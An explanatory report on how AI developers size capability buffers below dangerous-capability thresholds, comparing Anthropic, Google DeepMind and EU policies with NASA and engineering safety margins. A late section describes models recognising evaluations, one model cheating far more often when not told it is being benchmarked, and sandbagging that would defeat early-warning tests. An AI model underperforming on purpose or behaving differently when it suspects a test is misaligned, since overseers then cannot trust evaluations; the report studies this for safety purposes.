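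Engineers can use this correction to set a margin. Suppose they estimate a hanger's load at 100 units with a standard deviation of 10, and want at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that the real load exceeds the design load. They should design for 131 units under a normal distribution, but for 162 under the exponential distribution with s equal to 1 and errors equally likely in either direction. Shlyakhter and Kammen applied the method to population projections and to the chance of an extreme rise in sea level in *Uncertainties in Modeling Low Probability/High Consequence Events*.

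Later evidence supports the basic finding. Bailey's *Not Normal* (2016) analysed 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from fields including medicine and particle physics. Disagreements of five standard deviations were up to 100,000 times more frequent than a simple calculation predicts.

Shlyakhter's correction is better supported than NASA's margin ratios because scientists have checked thousands of measurements, whereas very few systems have both a full risk assessment and a record of major accidents. But it only corrects the uncertainty in a quantity that someone has estimated, such as the load on a hanger, so engineers can't apply it to a failure mode missing from their list. Shlyakhter proposed using past errors to protect risk assessments against unsuspected errors. To correct a total accident probability this way, analysts would need many earlier totals to compare with reality,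 and the shortage of accidents would again be a problem.

### NASA's current guidance

NASA still recommends a margin for unknown and underappreciated risk. Dezfuli, Guarro and colleagues warn in *NASA Risk Management Handbook* (2024) that an assessment based only on identified scenarios is "systematically non-conservative". They cite the earlier study and give an example in which the calculated chance of losing the crew is 1 percent and the total is five times that, or 5 percent. *Understanding Risk* (2024), a NASA training presentation, likewise defines total risk as the risk from identified scenarios plus unknown and underappreciated risk. The handbook is not independent confirmation of the method, because Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett all helped write it.

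The handbook leaves the size of the margin to historical research and expert judgement. Analysts are meant to look for warning signs such as complexity, novelty and schedule pressure, and to find out how much worse similar projects turned out than calculated. The allowance for unknown and underappreciated risk is 400 percent of the known risk in the crew example, but only 50 percent in another example about the risk of exceeding a budget.

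*Guidance on the Implementation of an Objectives-Driven, Risk-Informed, and Case-Assured Framework* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, March 2025) is more general. It recommends conservative margins, redundancy and high quality as protection against unidentified sources of risk. It also explains how NASA set its risk limit for carrying crews to the International Space Station. NASA wanted new spacecraft to be at least as safe during ascent and entry as the Shuttle was at the end of its career, and used the Shuttle's risk assessment to set the limit at 1 in 300 missions. By then the Shuttle had flown more than 125 times, and most of its surprises had probably already been discovered. A new spacecraft with a calculated risk of 1 in 300 would therefore probably be more dangerous than the Shuttle was by then. With a margin ratio of 4, its calculated risk would have to be no more than 1 in 1,500.

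## How capability buffers for AI work

NASA can at least estimate the probability of losing a crew. AI developers seldom have even that for a catastrophe caused by a model, so they keep their reserve in the model's ability instead. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published safety policies and names capability thresholds as a common element. A developer that wants a buffer below a threshold needs to do four things:

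1. Set the threshold. One of Anthropic's, for example, is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical or biological weapons.
2. Build tests that a model will pass before it reaches the threshold. Passing is the bad result here, because it sets off the alarm.
3. Repeat the tests often enough that no model can cross the whole gap between one round and the next.
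4. Respond when a model passes, by strengthening the safeguards or by halting training or release until they are ready.

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes a kind of test in which novices work through a simulation of the main steps in a biological attack, with and without a model's help. If a developer sets its threshold at the point where the model doubles the novices' success rate from 10 to 20 percent, an early-warning test might trigger at 13 percent. Such trials are slow, so a developer can begin with a multiple-choice exam and run the harder tests only on models that do well.

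A hanger's load stays roughly the same for years, but developers expect each new model to be more capable than the last. They also intend to cross the threshold eventually, once they have the safeguards. A capability buffer is therefore more like the three-second gap that drivers keep behind the car in front than like spare steel. Its value depends on how much time it gives developers at the current rate of progress.

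### The first numbers

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, with tests that would trigger while a model was still that far below the threshold. It promised to repeat the tests at every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning (extra training after the main run) and better tools.

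Anthropic said it wanted a buffer because developers train models in a few distinct sizes and serious tests take a long time, so a company that means to stop short of a threshold may overshoot it. It said it made the buffer larger than the interval between tests so that training could continue safely during testing. It did not explain why it chose the specific numbers 4 and 6.

The worst case is a model that narrowly fails to trigger the tests. It is then just under a sixth of the way to the threshold in effective compute, and the next tests come after a fourfold rise:

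position at the next test = 4 × 1/6 = 2/3 of the threshold

room left = 6 / 4 = 1.5

Suppose a training run lasts 90 days, effective compute builds up steadily, and the model reaches the threshold on the last day. The model reaches one-sixth of the compute needed to reach the threshold on day 15. If Anthropic tests it just before then and sees nothing, the next tests fall on day 60, when effective compute has quadrupled. That leaves 30 days to finish the tests and decide whether to stop. Anthropic suggested that more dangerous levels of ability might need tests at every doubling. Here, those tests would fall on day 30 and leave 60 days.

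If a model triggered the tests and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the alarm proved premature, it could resume only after writing new tests and updating the published policy. If the model was close to the threshold, training would stay paused until the company had defined the next safety level and put the security for it in place. If the model had already crossed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and senior staff would consider deleting them.

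Anthropic also built a margin into the threshold itself. It counted a model as over the threshold if spending less than 1 percent of its original training cost on further work would get it there. This allowed for the possibility that someone would steal a model and improve it cheaply.

Google's first framework, published by Google DeepMind in May 2024, had a similar design. The company wanted to be confident that a model would pass the early-warning tests before it came within a factor of 6 in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a "critical capability level". It estimated that a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large. This fits the common practice of increasing model size and training data in equal proportion, which would make the model about 2.4 times as large (the square root of 6).

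| | Anthropic, 2023 | Google DeepMind, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer in effective compute | 6 times | at least 6 times |
| Rise between tests | 4 times | 6 times |
| Worst position at the next test | two-thirds of the threshold | at the threshold |
| Room left for testing and deciding | 1.5 times | none, if the buffer is exactly 6 |

Google said the buffer was meant to cover the gap between tests, which explains why it was at least as large as the interval. But Google gave no reason for choosing an interval of 6. With a buffer of exactly 6, the second tests in the 90-day example would fall on day 90, when the model reaches the threshold. Google therefore needed either tests that triggered earlier than its stated minimum or more frequent testing.

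### How long a buffer lasts

The time it takes to use up a buffer depends on how fast effective compute grows:

months = 12 × ln(buffer) / ln(growth per year)

Growth rates from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) can illustrate this. If a company triples its training compute in a year and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold. If the rate of progress then doubles, the company makes two years' progress in one, and effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic uses these figures to explain what it means by doubling the rate of progress, and does not present them as measurements.

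| Rise in effective compute | Time at ninefold growth | Time at 81-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 6 times (the whole buffer) | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| 4 times (between tests) | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| 1.5 times (room left at worst) | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |

Anthropic later set itself a target of about a month for a full round of testing and the decision that follows. In the worst case, a month of testing would leave about five weeks to spare at ninefold growth and about three days at 81-fold growth. These times are for progress from one model to the next. A single training run can cross the buffer faster, as in the 90-day example, where the model crossed all of it in 75 days.

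If progress doubles in speed, a developer has to square the buffer to keep the same warning time. About ten months of warning requires a sixfold buffer when effective compute grows ninefold a year, and a 36-fold buffer when it grows 81-fold a year. Progress may already have sped up by nearly this much. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the best score on the group's index of AI capabilities began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024. The index does not measure effective compute, so the comparison is rough. But if effective compute had been growing ninefold a year and sped up by the same proportion, the sixfold buffer that Anthropic had chosen seven months earlier would have gone from lasting almost ten months to lasting about five.

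The right size also depends on what the buffer is for. A developer willing to pause needs only enough room to test the model and decide whether to pause, which is how Anthropic's first policy worked. A developer that wants to finish its safeguards without pausing needs much more. If three months pass between tests, testing takes one month, and the safeguards take another eight, the buffer must last a year. It must then be a factor of 9 if growth is ninefold a year, or 81 if growth is 81-fold a year.

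### Anthropic drops the number

Anthropic removed the sixfold buffer in October 2024. According to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), a review of the first year found that Anthropic's tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the buffer. Anthropic could not confidently predict with its techniques how far a model was from a threshold, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It thought this posed minimal risk while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

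The new policy changed what happened when the evidence was unclear. Under the 2023 rule, a model counted as below the threshold until it triggered a test. From October 2024, Anthropic had to make a case that a model was far enough below the threshold, and otherwise treat it as having crossed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) lists what that case had to include:

- an account of the most likely and most serious ways the model could contribute to harm;
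- tests giving strong evidence that it lacked the necessary skills;
- evidence that a realistic attacker could not get much more out of it;
- an informal forecast of how much results would improve before the next full round of tests.

Anthropic did a full assessment when a model's effective compute reached four times that of the last model assessed, or when six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. It measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no better way to measure their effect. The interval had been three months, but testing that often left its teams too little time to improve the tests. Anthropic also left "headroom" for improvements that customers might make by fine-tuning a model after testing, or that thieves might make to a stolen one. If a model was just below the threshold, the officer in charge of the policy could limit further training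 to less than the usual fourfold increase.

This rule requires a larger margin when evidence is missing, much as the toxicologists' database factor does. The less Anthropic knows about a model, the further below the threshold the model must be to avoid the stronger safeguards. But the policy did not specify how far below was enough, and the chief executive and the same officer made the final decision.

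Anthropic applied the rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with its stronger "ASL-3" safeguards. It had not established that the model had reached the threshold for helping people with basic technical training make weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. The buffer worked as intended, because Anthropic added the safeguards without waiting for proof of danger.

Anthropic handled a later case differently. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, rather than treating the model as over the threshold. The report covered some of what would have been in the safety case required for a model that had crossed.

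Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy. Earlier versions had committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic reasons that if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace.

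Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, has no fixed buffer. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months on whether its models have crossed the thresholds and why the benefits justify the remaining risk. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It commits to delaying highly capable models if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all its competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. In other cases it says it would "strongly consider" a pause. The reports can still give early warning, but a warning no longer automatically leads to a halt.

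One of Anthropic's current thresholds is the automation of AI research. It counts as met if Anthropic's models could replace all its researchers at competitive cost, or if the speed of progress has doubled or seems about to double, plausibly because of AI. If the company waits until it observes the doubling, models will already be crossing the buffer below any other threshold in half the time. Anthropic acknowledges that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds that require milder safeguards may be sensible.

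### Google's alert thresholds and tracked levels

Google also dropped its sixfold figure, replacing it in the February 2025 version of its framework with the "alert threshold" that it still uses. The company said it might test more often or move the alert threshold if progress became too fast for the existing buffer. These changes would address the weakness of a fixed factor, provided that Google notices the acceleration in time.

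Version 3.1, from April 2026, describes alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than the critical levels but doesn't specify the gap. Google no longer ties its tests to a set rise in effective compute. It does a full assessment before first releasing a new frontier model to outsiders, and another if a later version has improved enough to undermine the earlier conclusion.

Google can also move the alert threshold closer to the critical level if a model sets off an alert but Google judges it to be still far from danger. That is reasonable if the old alert was much too sensitive, but it carries the risk that Feynman saw at NASA, where officials changed what counted as a failure after cracks appeared in the turbine blades. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed the same kind of correction but required the company to publish the change before resuming training.

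Version 3.1 also introduced "tracked capability levels", for harm that is significant but less than severe. These levels should help Google DeepMind spot less extreme risks sooner, according to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), an announcement the company updated in April 2026. A tracked level is a separate threshold with its own risk assessment and safeguards, whereas an alert threshold only warns that a model is approaching a critical level.

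A tracked level can still work as a buffer if it lies on the path to a critical one. The tracked level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons probably does, because it concerns the same kind of help to the same kind of people as the critical level. But *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of GovAI, points out that Google does not explain the difference between "significant" and "severe" harm. Without that explanation, nobody outside the company can judge how much warning the tracked level gives.

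The other tracked level concerns a model's ability to understand its own situation and get around basic oversight. The critical levels in the same category concern speeding up or automating AI research. A model might reach the tracked level or a critical level first, so the tracked level is a poor measure of how close a model is to the critical ones. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge had a similar mismatch, with plenty of reserve strength but too little stiffness.

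### The safety margin in the EU code

Companies that follow the EU's voluntary code can expect regulators to assume that they comply with the matching parts of the AI Act, as AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains. The code requires each company to define "systemic risk tiers" (measurable levels of model capability) in advance and describe the safeguards each tier would need. The company then applies a safety margin when it decides whether a model's risk is acceptable.

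The European Commission's text requires the margin to reflect later gains in ability, weak elicitation, safeguards that people get around, and how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. This is broader than the early buffers, which mainly covered the time between tests. A company still needs the margin after a model has crossed a threshold, because the safeguards may then be all that prevents harm. To account for past accuracy, a company could use a method like the one Benjamin and colleagues used for NASA. If later work showed that its last ten assessments had underestimated its models by up to a factor of 3 in effective compute, the company would have a reason to keep a margin of at least a factor of 3 for the same error.

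The code does not set a number for the margin. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for companies that follow the code, similarly ties the margin to the level of uncertainty. But companies must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached, which they may give as a range or a set of probabilities. Such an estimate can show that a margin is too small. If a company sees a 20 percent chance of reaching the next tier within four months and plans its next tests in six months, it has accepted at least a 20 percent chance that a model will reach the tier before those tests.

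### Were the numbers worth having?

The best argument for a buffer is that tests are periodic and safeguards take time to build. A developer whose tests raise an alarm only at the threshold may not learn that a model is dangerous until after it has been released or stolen. With a buffer, the developer can find out earlier, and any overshoot will be smaller. Anthropic also expected that the buffer would usually spare it from withdrawing a model if it later found abilities its tests had missed. The timing argument does not rely on unknown failure modes, because the delay between tests is a known problem.

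Critics can reply that nobody derived the numbers. A derivation would need a growth rate, the time between tests, the time to complete them and the time to respond. Neither company calculated its factor of 6 from these, and Anthropic later admitted that it could not confidently measure the distance the factor was supposed to guarantee. The GovAI post similarly argues that Google could better justify the thresholds themselves.

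Aircraft designers could not derive their safety factor of 1.5 either, but they took it from aircraft that were already flying safely. No AI developer had a comparable record of models that had approached a dangerous threshold with a sixfold buffer. The sixfold figure was more like the toxicologists' original factor of 100, a round guess that people could apply consistently until they had something better.

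People can check whether a company has kept to a number, even a guessed one, but they can't do this with "sufficiently far" or "marginally earlier". Because its policy set the number at 6, Anthropic was able to report in 2024 that it had fallen short. Anthropic also had a fair reason for dropping the number, which was that a precise figure nobody can measure may give false confidence.

A developer could instead state its buffer in months and publish the growth rate it assumes. Ten months' warning requires a factor of 6 at one rate and 36 at another, so publishing the rate would let outsiders object if it looked too low. The developer would still have to measure how far a model is from the threshold, which Anthropic said in 2024 it could not do with confidence.

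## Whether a buffer covers errors in measuring AI capability

A capability buffer is better suited to errors in measuring ability than to most other surprises. If a model is more capable than its tests showed, or the next model improves more than its developer expected, the error uses up some of the buffer, which is itself a margin of capability. Similarly, the Brooklyn Bridge stood despite bad wire because it had enough spare strength to make up for the weakness.

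Anthropic's original sixfold buffer left room for an error of only 1.5 times, because the fourfold interval between tests took up the rest. If tests understate a model's position by a factor g in effective compute, and the next model improves by a factor j more than the developer planned, the developer needs

buffer ≥ interval between tests × g × j

If the interval between tests is a factor of 4, the tests understate capability by a factor of 2, and an unexpected improvement adds another factor of 2, the buffer must be at least a factor of 16 (4 × 2 × 2). It must be larger still to allow time to finish the tests and respond.

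### Tests show the least a model can do

A model can do any task it completes in testing, but it may fail a task either because it lacks the ability or because the testers gave it poor instructions or the wrong tools. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on ability but not an upper bound, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out the most a model can do.

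One of their examples is a set of hacking tests in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of a common type of memory flaw. Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software and tools that let a model act. It exploited 71 percent of the flaws on its first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. If a developer had set an alarm at 20 percent, the first tests would have stayed well below it, although the model could already score far above it with better scaffolding.

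That result is from 2024, and Barnett and Thiergart thought later models might depend less on scaffolding because developers would train them to carry out long, multi-step tasks as agents. The result is better evidence of how large an elicitation error can be than of how large it usually is.

How much elicitation is enough depends on the danger. To rule out misuse, testers only need to get more out of a model than attackers could. Testers may have an advantage, such as access to a version without safety training, but they lose it if someone steals the model. Barnett and Thiergart are more worried about a model that acts on its own against its developer's wishes, since it might use abilities that no human tester had brought out.

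### More tokens, higher scores

Even with good tools, an agent may fail because its testers stop it too early. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this in 2026 by giving agents different budgets of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports these results:

| Tasks | Token budget | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's narrow hacking tasks | 10 million or more | About 8% of tasks solved only at this level, some needing up to 50 million |
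| Software engineering | From 1 million to 10 million | Performance about 25% higher |
| Maths and academic questions | From 1 million to as much as 5 million | Performance about 22% higher |
| A simulated cyberattack that would take an expert about 20 hours | At least 30 million | No model finished with less |
| Health questions | The usual budget | No further gain from a larger one |

Agents seem to gain most when they can check their own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack. A developer may therefore need a larger buffer for hacking than for abilities where the model gets little feedback.

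Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI compared the fewest tokens that any agent needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take, using 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks. The relationship was roughly

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^k, with k between about 0.7 and 1

so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. An hour-long task costs an agent millions of tokens and a week-long one costs billions. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a serious cyberattack is likely to be a long task.

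AISI also estimated the length of hacking task that the best models complete 80 percent of the time. It was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. In earlier tests at the smaller budget, AISI had found that this length doubled every 4.7 months. At that pace, the roughly 2.8 doublings from 2 to 14 hours would take about 13 months. A developer who kept testing with 2.5 million tokens would not see a 14-hour result until then, even though the best models could already achieve it with 50 million. The sixfold buffer lasts less than ten months at ninefold growth, so it would not cover the error.

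But the pace depends on the token budget. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the doubling time shrinks in proportion, to about 2.9 months, the same error equals only about 8 months of progress. The buffer would then just cover the error, leaving little for the gap between tests.

A small token budget can also distort comparisons between a new model and an old one. Developers sometimes clear a new model by showing that it scores below one they have already judged safe, which the Frontier Model Forum calls a relative capability assessment. But AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a small budget holds them back more. With more tokens, one recent model went from 40 minutes to 4 hours, while the best models went from 2 hours to 14, so their lead grew from 80 minutes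 to 10 hours.

Testers can avoid much of this error by raising the token budget until the score stops rising, and AISI is trying to work out the smallest budget that is enough. It makes little sense to keep a large buffer against an error that a developer could remove by paying for more tokens. But the longest tests are expensive. On MirrorCode, a test by Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one recent model used up to a billion tokens. As tokens get cheaper, attackers may also be able to afford budgets that testers thought unrealistic when the model came out. A buffer is more useful against the error that remains.

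### When the next model jumps

Even if a developer could test today's model perfectly, it would still have to guess how capable the next one will be. In June 2026, Ho estimated in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review for Epoch AI, that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend in exploiting software flaws. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

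As an illustration, seven months at ninefold yearly growth corresponds to

9^(7/12) ≈ 3.6 times as much effective compute

This conversion assumes that effective compute was growing ninefold a year along the earlier trend and that the ability to exploit flaws depends only on effective compute. If one model had narrowly missed triggering Anthropic's sixfold alarm, and the next had made a jump of this size on top of the planned fourfold rise, the second model would have been at 2.4 times the threshold when the next tests began. The buffer would have had to be at least 4 × 3.6, or about 14, to cover the jump. If effective compute was growing 81-fold a year, seven months corresponds to a factor of 13, and the buffer would have had to be about 52.

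We cannot tell from one jump how often jumps happen. Anthropic's internal scores on its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index add a few data points. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of figures that Anthropic published in December, reports that three unreleased models scored 175.8 in August 2026, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum post about an earlier chart of these scores, cites a trend of 29 points a year, or 2.4 a month. The six-point rise between August and September equals about two and a half months of progress at that rate. That is much less than seven months, but the index combines many tests into one number, so it will smooth out a jump in any one skill.

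A sudden rise can also be the start of faster growth. When dprkay redrew the chart, a jump at the first Mythos model followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fitted the data well. A developer can absorb a single jump with a fixed amount of extra room, but faster growth uses up every later buffer sooner. If effective compute followed the steeper slope, a developer would need a buffer of about 19 (6^1.63) to get the warning time that a factor of 6 used to give. The chart has so few models that it is hard to tell a single jump from faster growth until several more appear.

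The buffer also assumes that a model will pass the early-warning tests well before it becomes dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the warning signs and the dangerous ability may have a common cause and appear together. For instance, a better way of using models might improve both at once. A larger buffer does not help in that case, because no earlier model would have passed the tests. AISI's results are another reason not to rely on a few warning tasks. On roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the set, newer models did worse than their predecessors even as average scores rose.

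### Effective compute as a scale

All these conversions treat effective compute as a single scale of ability. To calculate it, researchers estimate how much more computation an old training method would have needed to match a new one. They must decide what counts as a match, and a common choice is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training.

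Pretraining loss leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results on tasks such as writing code. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies use loss, along with other measurements, to limit how fast they advance. Anthropic's chief science officer replied the next month. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to it as the basis for a limit. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the main comparison, which uses OpenAI's own losses and scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index:

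| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, even though o3 was more capable. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. A developer who calculated effective compute from loss would have recorded almost no growth across the three, so a rule requiring tests at every fourfold rise in effective compute would not have triggered any.

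Loss can also fall quickly without an equal change in ability. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Two capability indexes show no such acceleration, according to Techkoll's Swedish article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The article also describes a possible explanation from METR researchers, that models differ in how well they use extra tokens when they answer. If so, a scale built on loss misses this ability, which AISI found to matter so much.

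Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has an interest in which limits the industry adopts, but the comparison does not depend on trusting Anthropic's loss figures. Kaplan also says that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, because better algorithms have contributed more to recent progress than extra computation. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) noted that "most" still allows the largest models to have used more. Even so, the adjustment for better algorithms is now a large part of any estimate of effective compute, and it is much harder to measure than the number of operations.

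The adjustment can also change with the size of the model. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a new design makes a small training run about 1.1 times as efficient, but makes a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. A developer who measured the gain on small models would underestimate the gain on the large one by a factor of about 3.6, which is more than the sixfold buffer could cover between tests. Davidson thinks the error is usually small in practice, because companies probably measure their progress every few months.

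Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure the adjustment directly by combining training data and model designs from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency, and better designs gave a 3.7-fold gain. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, compared with the threefold yearly gain in Anthropic's illustration. But the training runs were small, which may understate the gains for large models. Patel and Han also had to compare the models by their scores on ten fairly easy tests, because the training data varied too much to compare them by loss, and different tests could have given a different figure.

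Effective compute can still roughly measure progress between models that a company has trained in similar ways, but it is a poor measure of how far a model is from a particular threshold. The uneven jump in Mythos Preview's hacking skills shows that even two closely related abilities can be at different distances from a threshold.

Kaplan would track several things together, including a capability index measured after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. An index is harder to manipulate than loss, because a company could make its loss look worse with almost no effect on sales, whereas a worse index score usually means a worse product. If the index rises 29 points a year, a ten-month buffer would be about 24 points. Outsiders could not check that buffer against Epoch AI's public scores, because Anthropic's version of the index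 includes many private tests and the two sets of scores are not directly comparable, according to online notes titled *Epoch AI*. A general index also gives little information about a specific danger such as help with biological weapons, so a developer would still need separate tests for each threshold.

### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96 percent of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such an evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers and users want. The finding does not show that the model hid any ability.

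A model's suspicion that it is being tested can greatly change how it behaves. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tempted the related model Claude Fable 5.2 to cheat. It cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the instructions began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment used one environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If they hold up, testers who saw the 7 percent figure would underestimate cheating elsewhere by a factor of about five.

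Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 found internal signs in 43 percent of transcripts that the model treated a situation as a test and let this shape a choice, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, nobody can work out how much to adjust the audit's results.

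Tests of ability are less exposed to this problem. A model cannot fake exploiting a flaw that it can't exploit, so a success counts even if the model knows it is in a test. Awareness might also lead it to try harder. But a model could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The AISI result suggests that a recent model often considers that it might be in a test. This would make sandbagging easier, but it is not evidence that any model has done it.

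Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, would defeat a buffer in a way that a small token budget does not. Suppose an early-warning alarm goes off at a score of 13 percent. If testers use too few tokens, scores will be too low but will still tend to rise as models improve, so the alarm will eventually go off. A model that deliberately scores 12 percent will do so whether its real ability is 15 percent or 60 percent. Its score then gives no information about how far it is from the capability threshold, and lowering the alarm to 8 percent would not help if the model aimed for 7 percent.

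Developers therefore need other defences against deliberate underperformance. They can compare scores with and without cues that suggest a test, or fine-tune the model on the task, which may make it perform at its full ability. Barnett and Thiergart think fine-tuning could work for known skills, such as finding familiar software flaws, but not for superhuman abilities, because nobody can supply the training examples.

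### Records that would let a developer size a buffer

For errors that do not depend on whether the model detects signs of testing, developers could size a buffer from their own past errors, as NASA tried to do for spacecraft. The most useful record would list each model's scores before release and the best results anyone later got from the same model on the same tests. It would also need to list the tools and token budget used each time, because otherwise nobody could tell whether better elicitation or a larger budget had raised the score.

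A developer could state each gap in months, by working out how long ordinary progress would have taken to reach the later score under the original test conditions. The 2-hour and 14-hour results from AISI imply a gap of about 13 months in this sense. Suppose, purely for illustration, that ten earlier models had gaps of 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 13 months. Seven months would have covered nine of the ten. If tests are three months apart and take one month to finish, the buffer should last

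7 + 3 + 1 = 11 months

which is a factor of 7.5 at ninefold growth or 56 at 81-fold growth. A developer who wanted to cover all ten gaps would need 17 months. Even then, if the next model's gap came from the same distribution as the others, it would have a 1 in 11 chance of being larger than any of them.

AISI found that newer models benefit more from extra tokens, so the next gap may well come from a different distribution from past ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes AI research abilities as getting harder to measure. A developer should therefore give more weight to recent gaps and check whether they are growing.

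Developers would also have to retest every old model on a schedule, such as six and twelve months after release, with the best tools then available. If they record only the abilities that users happen to discover, a neglected model will seem to have had no gap. To estimate the size of jumps as well, developers should write down a forecast for each new model before testing it and keep the forecasts that turned out wrong.

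Outsiders currently see little of this kind of evidence. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers advance faster. METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question. A record of test errors should be easier to release than research methods, because it can show how wrong a company's scores were without revealing how it built its models.

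## Whether a buffer covers AI failures nobody has listed

A record of past test errors would help a developer decide how far to stay below its thresholds for hacking or biology, but it could not show whether that buffer offers any protection against a harm that no threshold describes.

The lists of dangers in AI safety policies are short. When METR compared twelve policies in December 2025, the most common entries were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Google added harmful manipulation and misalignment, where a model works against what people intend. Google derives its critical levels from the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm, and the EU code calls for tiers for each risk that a company has identified. A threshold probably has to be written this way, for a harm someone has already identified. But a harm missing from the list has no threshold for a developer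 to stay a set distance below.

### General ability as a load

Supporters of buffers can reply that the different thresholds depend largely on the same abilities. To do serious harm, a model usually has to plan, write working code or persuade people, so a model that is worse at all of these can do less damage however it fails. General ability would then be like the weight on a hanger. Reducing the weight helps whether the steel is corroded, cracked or badly made, even if nobody knows which.

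A simple formula shows what such a limit would do:

expected harm = number of agents × chance that each one misbehaves × damage when it does

If a limit on general ability halves the damage from every kind of failure, it also halves the expected harm from the kinds nobody has listed.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives a similar reason for limits based on pretraining loss, and *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage. Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". Because developers may not be testing for them, Pachocki proposes limits that no company would cross until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that now check a model's written reasoning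 for signs of misconduct.

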